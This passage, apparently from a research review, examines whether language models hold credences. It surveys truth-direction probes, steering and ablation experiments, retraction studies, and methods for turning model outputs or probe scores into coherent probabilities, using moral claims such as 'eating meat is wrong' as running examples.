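A probe fitted on the two plain sentences points along (1, 2), because (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It classifies both plain sentences correctly but misclassifies both negated sentences, so its AUROC on negated sentences is 0. The direction (1, 0) classifies all four correctly. Adding the negated sentences to the training set yields this direction, because the true sentences then average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), a difference of (2, 0).

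The second number in each activation could stand for what Marks and Tegmark call "close association". Paris and France are closely associated with or without a "not" in the sentence, so this number is equally high for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can't distinguish association from truth.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a similar arrangement in real models from Google and Meta. True and false sentences separated within a plane. One direction in the plane worked for both plain and negated sentences, and another reversed with negation. This explained the earlier failures and suggested separating the two directions and relying on the one negation doesn't affect. Their classifier told simple true sentences from false ones with 94% accuracy.

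Bao and colleagues thought the models were at fault, not the probes. They trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones, for six topics. The probes failed on all six in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model they tested. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is lenient, but the trend agrees with Marks and Tegmark, who also found that probes generalize better to new kinds of sentences in larger models.

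### Layers, tasks and instructions

The plane may be only a stage in the model's processing. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer, mainly in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted on plain sentences about cities were nearly perfect on new sentences of that kind. The probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negations of such sentences, as in the imaginary model, but those from the middle layers onwards did well.

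Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction explained. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more. Bao and colleagues had also used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the failures they attributed to that model might have disappeared a few layers later. This does not explain the results of Levinstein and Herrmann, who used the last layers of LLaMA 30b. The age of that model seems a more likely cause.

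Truth directions also depend on how the model could work out the answer. A probe fitted on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false sentences about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25, although the sums and sentences have almost nothing in common. Probes did much worse on counting, which Poulis and colleagues tested with statements of exactly how many of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe fitted on such statements reached 0.82 on new ones, but a probe fitted on lists of two cities, where the model can check each city without counting, reached only 0.57 on them. In arithmetic, a probe fitted on expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three.

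Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. However, they tested only models with up to about 9 billion weights and did not check whether these models could answer the counting questions. If a model can't count the cities, it has no verdict for a probe to find. "Eating meat is wrong" could be either recalled or computed. A model may have learned a verdict from its training text, or it may have to weigh animal suffering against other considerations each time.

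The direction also depends on the instructions in the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared bare sentences with sentences that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the direction they fitted with the question was almost perpendicular to the one they fitted without it, while directions fitted with differently worded questions were similar. Including a question also helped probes transfer from expressions with two operations to city facts. Transfer was weak without a question, but the average AUROC reached 0.96 with one.

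One possible explanation is that a model has little need to judge whether a sentence is true when it is only processing it. False sentences are common in ordinary text, and a model can often predict the next word without detecting them. If so, the question would prompt what Chalmers calls an occurrent judgement, and readings from sentences alone could miss judgements that the model would make if asked. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that readings also depend on the preceding sentences, often including ones that are irrelevant to whether the sentence is true.

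### Plausible text and telltale wording

The best evidence that a probe has found something general is that it works on an unrelated subject. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on number comparisons in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. But the probes might have been detecting plausible text, since the probability a model gives a simple sentence is often closely correlated with whether the sentence is true. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between log probability and truth was 0.85 for sentences about cities and 0.95 for translations.

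For negated sentences these correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model rates France as the most likely country, even though this makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark therefore used negated sentences to separate truth from plausibility. They also trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. Where likely statements tended to be false, these plausibility probes did worse than chance at identifying true ones.

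A simpler worry is that the wording alone may be enough to tell true sentences from false ones. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on Marks and Tegmark's sentences without a language model, using only the short strings of letters and words in each sentence. On most sets the classifiers did little better than guessing, but on the number comparisons they were right 97% to 99% of the time. In a set of "larger than" sentences, for example, the words "than ninety" are a good sign that the sentence is false. A probe that scores 98% on number comparisons after training on number comparisons therefore shows almost nothing about the model.

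Wording-only classifiers fail when the subject changes. After training on number comparisons, they got 49% of Spanish translations right, whereas the published probes got up to 97%. Garg expresses the difference as the share of the possible improvement over wording that the probe achieves:

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94.

Probes trained on city sentences and their negations, then tested on negated translations, scored 96% to 99%, compared with 50% for wording alone. These results make it hard to argue that truth probes pick up only wording or plausibility, at least in these models. The models' activations contain something common to statements about arithmetic, geography and Spanish vocabulary.

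### Truth and its rivals

The property these subjects share may still be one that merely coincides with truth on the usual training sentences. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief because they used only uncontroversial statements.

Researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled, so they train probes mostly on sentences about which informed people agree. This makes it hard to tell whether a probe tracks truth or common opinion, and mistakes in the labels make it harder. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's science sentences include the claim that humans have five senses, which, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, is not clearly true. If that claim is labeled "true", a probe for common opinion fits the labels better than a probe for truth.

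A direction found without labels may still track majority opinion instead of truth, because majority opinion on everyday matters is also roughly coherent and would satisfy the consistency and confidence losses about as well as truth does.

To tell the rivals apart, researchers need sentences on which they disagree. The table gives some examples.

| Sentence | True? | Plausible as text? | Common opinion | Expert opinion |
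|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | For | For |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | No | For | For |
| Bats are blind. | No | Yes | Often for | Against |
| 48,317 + 22,906 = 71,223. | Yes | No | None | None |
| Eating meat is wrong. | Disputed | Yes | Divided | Divided |

Misconceptions such as the one about bats separate truth from common opinion. A researcher could fit a probe on sentences where the two coincide, then test it on a mix of misconceptions and truths that most people would deny. If the AUROC is near 1, the direction does not follow common opinion. An AUROC near 0 may well mean that it does, but the model might instead share the misconceptions, in which case a direction that tracked its own credences would also rank them above the truths. Researchers can make this less likely by using only misconceptions that the model reliably corrects when asked and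 does not rely on in other tasks.

Expert opinion is harder to separate from truth, because researchers take their labels from experts and cannot identify the sentences that experts currently get wrong. Long sums partly avoid this problem. Probably nobody has ever had an opinion about the long sum in the table, so a high score for it is unlikely to reflect expert opinion. Poulis and colleagues found transfer from sums to city facts, which is mild evidence that the direction tracks truth rather than expert opinion. However, their sums used small numbers, and a sceptic could reply that the direction tracks what experts would say if they did the calculation.

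In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma argues that no probe can match truth on every sentence. One problem case is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE". A correct probe would score this sentence as true if it is true, which would make it false, and as false if it is false, which would make it true. A middle score of 0.5 would resolve the simplest paradoxes, but the contradiction returns with a sentence stating that its own score is less than 0.5. The argument rules out a perfect truth detector for any language that can describe the detector. It gives no reason to distrust probes on ordinary sentences, and Jansma does not suggest otherwise. It also does not count against models having credences, since people's beliefs do not match the truth on every sentence either.

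A survey could measure common opinion on the claim about meat, and a poll of moral philosophers could measure expert opinion, but a researcher could not label the claim true or false without taking a side. Past moral errors are of limited help. Many people once believed that slavery was permissible, but the public and moral philosophers now both reject that claim, so a probe that ranks it low could be tracking common opinion, expert opinion or truth.

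## Whether the model uses the state when it answers and infers

A direction could track truth better than any of its rivals and still not be a credence, because the rest of the model might not use it. A probe can show that the activations contain information about truth, but the criterion of use that Herrmann and Levinstein propose also requires the model to draw on that information when it computes its output.

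### Information that does nothing

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a clear case of networks containing information they do not use. The networks count the objects in an image and share their basic design with language models, except that their tokens are patches of the image. In the final layer, probes could accurately recover the count from the tokens for the objects. But swapping in activations from another run at those tokens no longer changed the network's answer, so the answer did not depend on them. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count.

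Language models differ in how much of their decodable information they use. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports directions that encode the broader category a concept belongs to. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions predicted the category well and had a fair amount of control over the words the model produced. In Qwen3 14B, probes could often recover the category, but the directions controlled the words only weakly. A finding that one model uses such information may therefore not hold for another.

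To test for use, researchers change an activation partway through the model's processing and let the model continue from there. Steering adds some amount of a direction v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. If v has length 1, this is

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

In the earlier example, the activation (2, −1, 0.5) had a score of 1.6 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Steering with α = 1 gives (2.6, −1, 1.3), which scores 2.6. Ablating the direction from the original activation gives (1.04, −1, −0.78), which scores 0.

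If an ablation changes nothing, the model may not use the information, or it may have a second copy along another direction or at another token. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decodability is Not Causality* that an intervention should be complete, removing all the information about the property in question, and selective, leaving unrelated information alone. Neither is easy to guarantee when the internal state is a list of several thousand numbers.

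### One intervention from start to finish

In the best-known early test, Marks and Tegmark tried to make a model treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false, by shifting its activations along a truth direction. They fitted the direction on one subject, such as the locations of cities, and tested it on another, Spanish vocabulary, where a direction that encoded only facts about cities should have had no effect.

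They changed the activations at the end of the statement, in the band of layers where swapping activations between runs had affected the model's output. In LLaMA-2-13B, this band runs from around layer 8 to about the layer where they fitted their probes.

The shift must be large enough to matter but not so large that it breaks the model. Marks and Tegmark chose the amount that turns the average false statement into the average true one by the probe's own standard. For the difference of means, this is simply μ⁺ − μ⁻. A logistic regression direction w need not point from one average to the other, so they rescaled it to cw, where

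c = w · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / (w · w).

The prompt contained two labelled examples, one stating that "fruta" means "goat", with the label FALSE, and one stating that "carne" means "meat", with the label TRUE. A third statement followed, for instance that "nariz" means "giraffe", and the model had to supply the label. Marks and Tegmark recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Call the average of this difference D⁺ for true statements, D⁻ for false ones, and D* for false ones after the shift. The effect of the intervention is then

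(D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻).

With invented numbers, if D⁺ is 0.5, D⁻ is −0.4 and D* is 0.365, the effect is 0.765 / 0.9 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the shift made the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones.

As a control, Marks and Tegmark ran the same test with the direction from their plausibility probes, fitted on likely and unlikely text. If this direction worked as well as a truth direction, there would be little reason to attribute the effect to truth.

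| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Number comparisons ("larger" and "smaller") | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
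| Likely and unlikely text (control) | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text (control) | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The best truth direction almost completely reversed the models' labels. A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how strongly its direction changed them. In the 13B model, logistic regression and difference of means were similarly accurate when fitted only on statements about cities, but their effects in turning false into true were 0.13 and 0.77, respectively.

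The control is a problem, though, because in the 13B model the plausibility direction had a larger effect than the direction from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why it worked so well. Part of the reason may be that they tested on translations, and true translations are also far more probable as text. The gap between 0.95 and 0.27 in the last column is the best evidence that truth has an effect separate from plausibility. A stricter test would run the same intervention on negated translations, where the plausible ending usually makes the statement false.

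Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria together. They fitted probes to whole-layer activations and to single attention heads, which run in parallel within a layer and each contribute separately to its activation. Larger models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' subsequent behavior. Training on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard take them to support the view that language models can have attitudes to propositions on some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal functionalism.

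Their conclusion is reasonable for factual sentences. But moderate coherence is a more serious weakness for moral sentences, where researchers must rely mainly on coherence and use.

### Taking back an answer

Labelling statements TRUE or FALSE is a narrow task, and a belief should also affect what a model does without being asked. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied whether a model spontaneously takes back a wrong answer. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City answers "Hillary Clinton". They kept only wrong answers that the same model contradicted in a separate conversation, for instance when asked where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue writing after its answer.

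The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. On questions about professions and birthplaces, Llama3.1-8B retracted 26% of them, Olmo2-7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. Yang and Jia trained probes on correct and incorrect answers to ordinary trivia questions, with no retractions in the training data. The probes' scores predicted poorly whether a new answer was correct, but they predicted much better whether the model would retract it. Retractions happened mostly when the score was low. So in many of the failures, the model could give the relevant fact when asked directly, but its activations when it answered did not mark the answer as wrong.

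Yang and Jia then steered Llama3.1-8B at the last token of its answer, in layers 6 to 14, using 1.2 times the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect trivia answers. The model took back 26% of its wrong answers without steering, 93% when steered towards "incorrect", and under 1% when steered towards "correct".

Steering did not make the model better at finding its mistakes. The proportion of its retractions that were of wrong answers fell from 90% to 52%, which implies that it also retracted about 87% of its correct answers, up from about 3%. That would be a serious flaw in a method for making models more honest, but it counts as evidence that the model uses the state as a belief, since someone convinced that an answer was wrong would withdraw it even if it was right.

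Steering could have increased retractions simply by making the model generate more text. Without steering, Llama3.1-8B stopped immediately after its answer 74% of the time, which left no chance for a retraction. Steering towards "incorrect" cut this to 0.2%. Yang and Jia therefore added the word "is" after the answer to force the model to continue. This alone raised the share of wrong answers it retracted to 57%, so stopping early explained part of the effect. But with "is" added, steering towards "incorrect" still raised the share to 97%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 32%.

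Yang and Jia also traced how the change spread. Attention has weights, which determine how much a token takes from each earlier token, and values, which determine what it takes. They copied parts of a steered run into an unsteered one, again with "is" added. Copying the weights of the most affected heads raised the share only from 57% to 59%, but copying the values at the answer's last token raised it to 98%. The steering had mainly changed what later tokens took from the answer.

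Steering also affected arithmetic. Yang and Jia collected 188 word problems that Llama3.1-8B had got wrong and steered the model near the point of its first mistake. In one problem, a 200 GB download stops at 40% and has to restart from the beginning, but the model had calculated the time for only the remaining 60%. After steering towards "incorrect", it corrected this and counted the whole file again. The model solved 38% of the 188 problems when steered towards "incorrect" and 18% when steered towards "correct". The 18% is probably because almost any disturbance corrects some failed attempts, so the difference of about 20 percentage points is a fairer estimate of the benefit.

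Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write long deliberations before answering and often retract what they have said. A signal at the last token of an answer may not have the same influence in those models as in the ones they tested, because reasoning models do much of their checking in text.

### From a premise to a conclusion

A person who stops believing a premise should become less confident in what follows from it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten and colleagues tested whether models do the same by giving them a school science question, some premises, and then a proposed answer as the hypothesis. One question was whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. These support the answer "December" and contradict "June".

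Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of the premises in Llama-2-13B towards falsehood, using the layers and method of Marks and Tegmark, and left the text unchanged. They then read the hypothesis along the same direction. The readings fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that the premises supported, and rose for hypotheses that the premises contradicted. If the shift had merely leaked from the premises into later tokens, both readings would have fallen.

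The effect could also come from damage that makes the premises harder to use. Supported hypotheses start with high readings and contradicted ones with low readings, so such damage would pull both towards 0.5. A random shift of the same size would show how much of the effect is damage. Some evidence already favours the belief interpretation, since shifts of equal size along different truth directions had different effects. The logistic regression direction again had the weakest effect.

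The effect is also modest. Schouten and colleagues found that in the smaller Llama-2-7B, stating the premises in the prompt raised the average reading for a supported hypothesis from about 0.5 to between 0.84 and 0.92 for probes fitted on prompts with premises, and to between 0.53 and 0.78 for probes fitted on prompts without them. If premises move the readings in the 13B model by 0.3 or more, then either most of their influence does not go through the truth direction, or the intervention captured only part of that direction. Schouten and colleagues conclude that such directions are one of the causes of these inferences.

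The readings also respond to text that should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or irrelevant statements and measured how much each moved the reading, relative to the real premises. For Llama-2-7B probes fitted without premises, irrelevant statements moved the reading 0.8 to 1.2 times as much as the real premises did. For probes fitted on prompts with premises, the ratio fell to about 0.6. Random characters had effects of a similar size.

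The model itself seems to cause part of the problem. When Schouten and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect", irrelevant statements still had 0.9 times the effect of the real premises. A state that changes this much in response to irrelevant text might still be a credence, since people are also swayed by irrelevant things. But it would be unreliable, and a single reading would mean little.

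### Has steering changed the judgement?

Steering can push activations into a range that never occurs in normal use, where the model's behaviour is no evidence of how it ordinarily works. Matching the shift to the gap between the average activations for true and false statements reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because each layer adds to what it receives from the one before, so shifts at nine successive layers can add up to much more than one gap. Yang and Jia chose their settings by hand to avoid the output that too much steering produced. Llama3.1-8B wrote "nor" after every answer when they steered it in layers 0 to 30, and Olmo2-7B frequently wrote "Nope" when they doubled the steering strength.

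Smaller interventions answer this objection better. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a confidence direction by subtracting the model's average activation on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones. Steering along this direction shifted the activations at each layer by at most 6% of their typical size. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between these two settings, but stayed far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model could still answer questions while being steered.

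Tiwari and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates an activation as a sum of components, or "features", from a long list. Removing one set of 16 features took away 5.7% of the activation's size and changed 12% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing another set took away 13.9% but changed only 6% of the answers. If the answers had changed merely because the activations had moved too far, the larger removal should have changed more of them.

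Steering might change a model's words without changing its judgement, and this is harder to rule out. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, a direction that raises the probability of the word "TRUE" would produce strong results even if the model's assessment of the statement stayed the same. The retraction study provides better evidence, because its direction came from trivia answers but also altered continuations in which the model brought up birthplaces or recalculated a download. Schouten and colleagues avoid output words by measuring the effect on another sentence's activations.

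Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities statistically. They attribute 67% of the effect on abstention to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule by which the model turns confidence into a decision. These figures are less informative than they look, because the measure of the shift in confidence includes the change in the probability of the "abstain" option, and the outcome to be explained is whether the model picks that option. A direction that only made the model reluctant to abstain would therefore also count as a shift in confidence.

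The results from Gemma-2-9B give the objection some support. Tiwari and colleagues told the model to answer incorrectly. If it first judged whether a statement was true and then said the opposite, weakening its internal signal of truth should have led to more "True" answers. In one test on 800 statements, removing 16 features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This looks more like a signal that promotes the word "True" than a judgement that the model uses to choose an incorrect answer. However, the model answered "True" to nearly nine statements in ten before the intervention, so it was hardly following the instruction. A model that reliably answered incorrectly when told to would provide a better test.

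A direction can also predict the answer well while the model relies on only part of it. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole truth direction in Gemma-2-9B, 18% of the answers changed, compared with about 1% when they removed random features. The model therefore used something along that direction, at least in the one layer they examined. But the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe accounted for only about a third of this effect. The 16 features from the earlier comparison that ranked highly for both alignment with the probe and the model's sensitivity to them accounted for two thirds.

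Removing the features closest to the probe shifted the probe's score more than three times as much as removing the influential features, but changed about half as many answers. A truth score can therefore rise or fall substantially because of features that have little effect on what the model does. This is the most troubling result for reading credences from a probe, because the model might behave the same way towards two statements with different scores.

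## How the state is turned into a number between 0 and 1

Researchers who find a state that a model clearly uses still need a way to get a number from it before they can say it is a credence of 0.7. They can use the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or the score a probe computes from the activations. Both methods involve choices that change the number without changing anything in the model.

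### From "yes" to a credence

Next-token probabilities already lie between 0 and 1, but they apply to words. Hofweber and colleagues link them to propositions through what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and let as(p) be the total probability of all replies that affirm p, such as "yes", "yeah" or "I couldn't agree more". Let ds(p) be the total probability of all replies that deny it. The model's credence in p is then

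cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose we ask whether eating meat is wrong, and a model gives a probability of 0.20 to "yes", 0.07 to other affirmations, 0.10 to "no", 0.02 to other denials, and the remaining 0.61 to replies that avoid the question. The credence is the affirmative share of the direct answers, 0.27 / 0.39 ≈ 0.69. Using the probability of "yes" alone would give 0.20, which is too low because it treats every evasion as a denial. Hofweber and colleagues accept a shortcut that counts only "yes" and "no", which here gives 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a similar method as standard practice, in which experimenters take the probabilities of "true" and "false" and rescale them to add up to 1.

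Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it. They agree that replies like "triangle" or "Basingstoke" are irrelevant to what the model believes. But "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the proposition, and the formula leaves them out. Including them is difficult, because each has a probability and also expresses a degree of confidence. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

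Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies because they want to be able to check whether a model's hedges match its credence, and that comparison would be partly circular if the hedges helped determine the credence. This is a good reason, but the exclusion is a drawback for moral questions. If a model replies "I'm quite unsure" with probability 0.98, "yes" with 0.019 and "no" with 0.001, the formula gives it a credence of 0.95, although it almost always expresses doubt.

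The probability also depends on how the question is worded. Keeling and Street point out that models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", which ask the same thing. Researchers could average over many wordings, but they would have to decide which ones to include. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict their account to "revealed" belief, meaning belief that shows in a model's answers, so the account would give the wrong credence for a model that lies.

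### Temperature and sampling

The scores that a model rescales into next-token probabilities are called logits. The rescaling depends on a setting called the temperature, T, which users can raise to make the text more varied. If we compare only "yes" and "no", the rescaled probability of "yes" is

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where g is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". For a gap of 2, this gives 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.73 at a temperature of 2, and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5. If these numbers were all credences, users could make a model more or less opinionated by changing a setting.

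Sampling methods cause a similar problem for researchers who estimate credences from how often a model repeats an answer. One common method, top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If "yes" has a probability of 0.88 and the threshold is 0.8, the model will say "yes" every time.

Keeling and Street reply to both worries. Developers usually train models at a temperature of 1, so the probabilities at that setting are the ones that training adjusted. Sampling from all tokens in proportion to those probabilities adds no further distortion. This convincingly answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it only establishes which number to read. Keeling and Street say we still lack an explanation of why that number would reflect a model's credences.

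The reply also works better for base models, whose probabilities estimate how texts continue, than for assistants. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that the token probabilities of fine-tuned chat models do not correspond to an underlying distribution of texts. If raters consistently preferred "no" to "yes" on some topic, training could push the probability of "no" close to 1 without making the model more confident. This is awkward for Hofweber and colleagues, who think a model trained on text generally needs training for truthfulness before it has beliefs at all.

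### From a probe score to a probability

A probe's raw scores only rank the sentences, and any increasing function of the scores gives the same ranking and therefore the same AUROC. Researchers usually convert a score s to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ(as), where a is a slope. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.69 with a slope of 1 and 0.92 with a slope of 3. For a difference-of-means probe, neither slope is more natural, because doubling the length of the direction doubles every score.

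Researchers can choose the slope a by calibration. They fit σ(as + b) to sentences with known truth values so that the outputs match how often sentences with a given score s are true. With b = 0, a slope of 1 fits if 69% of the sentences scoring about 0.8 are true, and a slope of 3 fits if 92% are. They would then have to assume that a map fitted on factual sentences also holds for moral sentences, which have no agreed labels.

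The map also depends on what share of the test sentences are true. Suppose a slope of 1 is right for a set in which half are true. A score of 0.8 then means odds of about 2.2 to 1 that a sentence is true, or a probability of 0.69. If the set instead had four true sentences for every false one, with the scores of each kind distributed as before, the odds would be four times higher, about 8.9 to 1, and the same score would map to a probability of 0.90.

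Even a perfectly calibrated probe may fail to measure the model's confidence. For example, a model might be completely certain of all its beliefs about the capitals of small countries, even though 30% of them are wrong. A calibrated probe could give each of these beliefs 0.7. That would help someone decide how far to trust the model, but it would understate the model's own confidence.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) warn that a probe trained on researchers' labels may learn to reproduce what the researchers know. For example, researchers can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but the model may never have encountered Bissau. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also stress that mapping a score into the range from 0 to 1 does not calibrate it.

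A map fitted on one kind of prompt may not suit another. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies probes fitted on plain statements to statements in a chat format. The probes still separated true from false statements well, but the offset (b in the formula above) changed, so the study reports differences between scores instead of absolute values. Such differences could also show whether a model's confidence rose after an argument, but not whether it rose from 0.2 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.8.

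All this assumes that confidence varies along a straight line in the model's activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) found curves in a case where the researchers knew what the model ought to expect. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The activations for different averages, from 300 to 700, lay along a curve, and so did those for different spreads. A probe fitted to tell an average of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve.

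When Sarfati and colleagues steered the model in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700, its predictions at the halfway point centred on 500 but were spread too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to what it should have been. A straight-line shift can therefore change the uncertainty in a model's predictions as well as their average.

If credences in ordinary sentences lie on a gentle curve, a well-chosen map could correct for it, but if the curve bends back on itself, two different credences could get the same score, and no map could separate them. Sarfati and colleagues studied only numerical sequences and say that extending their results to natural language is an open problem.

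### Testing the numbers for coherence

Suppose a method gives 0.8 to "eating meat is wrong" and 0.35 to "eating meat is not wrong", which add up to 1.15. If someone could settle bets on the matter, a person with these credences would pay $0.80 for a ticket worth $1 if the first sentence is true and $0.35 for a similar ticket on the second. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so the person would lose $0.15 whichever sentence is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

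Hofweber and colleagues rely instead on James Joyce's accuracy argument. The penalty for each credence is its squared distance from the truth, as in the Brier score. Lowering both credences by 0.075, to 0.725 and 0.275, reduces the total penalty from 0.163 to 0.151 if eating meat is wrong, and from 1.063 to 1.051 if it is not. Anyone who aims at the truth therefore has reason to prefer the coherent pair.

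Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a norm for believers who aim at truth, not as part of the definition of credence. A sum of 1.15 would then make the model less rational, but the model could still have credences. They also report related experiments on models trained from scratch on data with a controlled amount of incoherence. The models' internal probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the data were. A model might therefore give incoherent answers about meat because it had learned its contradictory training texts well.

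A probe can also produce a sum of 1.15 because the researchers chose the wrong map. Reducing b by about 0.38 turns 0.8 and 0.35 into 0.73 and 0.27, which add up to 1. Such a correction always exists for a single pair, so the test is informative only if the same map has to work for many pairs.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* reports that at most 0.21% of the measured pairs were exactly coherent in every combination of model and subject. Small measurement errors are enough to break an exact equality, so the size of the violations matters more than their number.

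*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how incoherent a model's forecasts are by the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. Andrews and Sarkar asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns and found substantial incoherence. It was greater when the events had richer logical relationships, and adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase it tenfold.

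*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A | B) · P(B) + P(A | not B) · P(not B).

If a model has a credence of 0.5 that fish feel pain, 0.8 that eating fish is wrong if they do, and 0.2 that it is wrong if they don't, then to be coherent, its overall credence that eating fish is wrong should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The least coherent model was about 4.5 times as incoherent as the most coherent one. Persistent incoherence occurred on particular questions, was unrelated to how long the models reasoned, and was a sign that the answer was wrong.

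Researchers could run both tests on moral questions, but the tests concern the probabilities that models give when asked, which may differ from those a probe would find.

### What a score near 0.5 can mean

A reading of 0.5 for "eating meat is wrong" sounds like uncertainty, but several quite different situations can produce it.

| Reason for the reading | Example | What further tests should show |
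|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model knows almost nothing about a small town and has to judge which of two countries it is in. | A little evidence moves the reading a long way. |
| Balanced evidence | The model knows that a coin is fair and has to judge whether it will land heads. | More evidence of the same kind leaves the reading near 0.5. |
| Disagreement among sources | Half the training texts affirm a claim and half deny it. | Naming an author in the prompt moves the reading towards that author's view. |
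| No truth-value | The sentence is about a place that does not exist. | Arguments for and against have little effect on the reading. |
| A weak probe | The model has a firm view that the probe cannot detect. | A better probe gives a reading near 0 or 1. |

A person should respond to new information differently depending on whether a credence of 0.5 comes from ignorance or from balanced evidence. Suppose someone doesn't know a coin's bias and considers every bias equally likely. Their credence that the first toss will land heads should be 0.5, and after four heads in a row their credence in a fifth should be 5/6, or about 0.83. If they are certain that the coin is fair, their credence should stay at 0.5. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a single reading, so they would have to add evidence and measure again.

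For the claim about meat, balanced evidence and disagreement among sources are both plausible explanations of a middling score. If the sources disagree, the score might reflect the views of the people who wrote the training texts and be only weak evidence of the model's own assessment. The claim may also lack a truth-value. Noncognitivists think that moral judgements are attitudes such as approval or commitment, not beliefs about moral facts. On their view, a middling score could reflect mild disapproval.

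Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad developed a probe with a separate category for statements that are neither true nor false as far as the model can tell. Their examples include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. They fitted separate probes to recognise true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, then combined the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They also used conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with more than one label indicates uncertainty.

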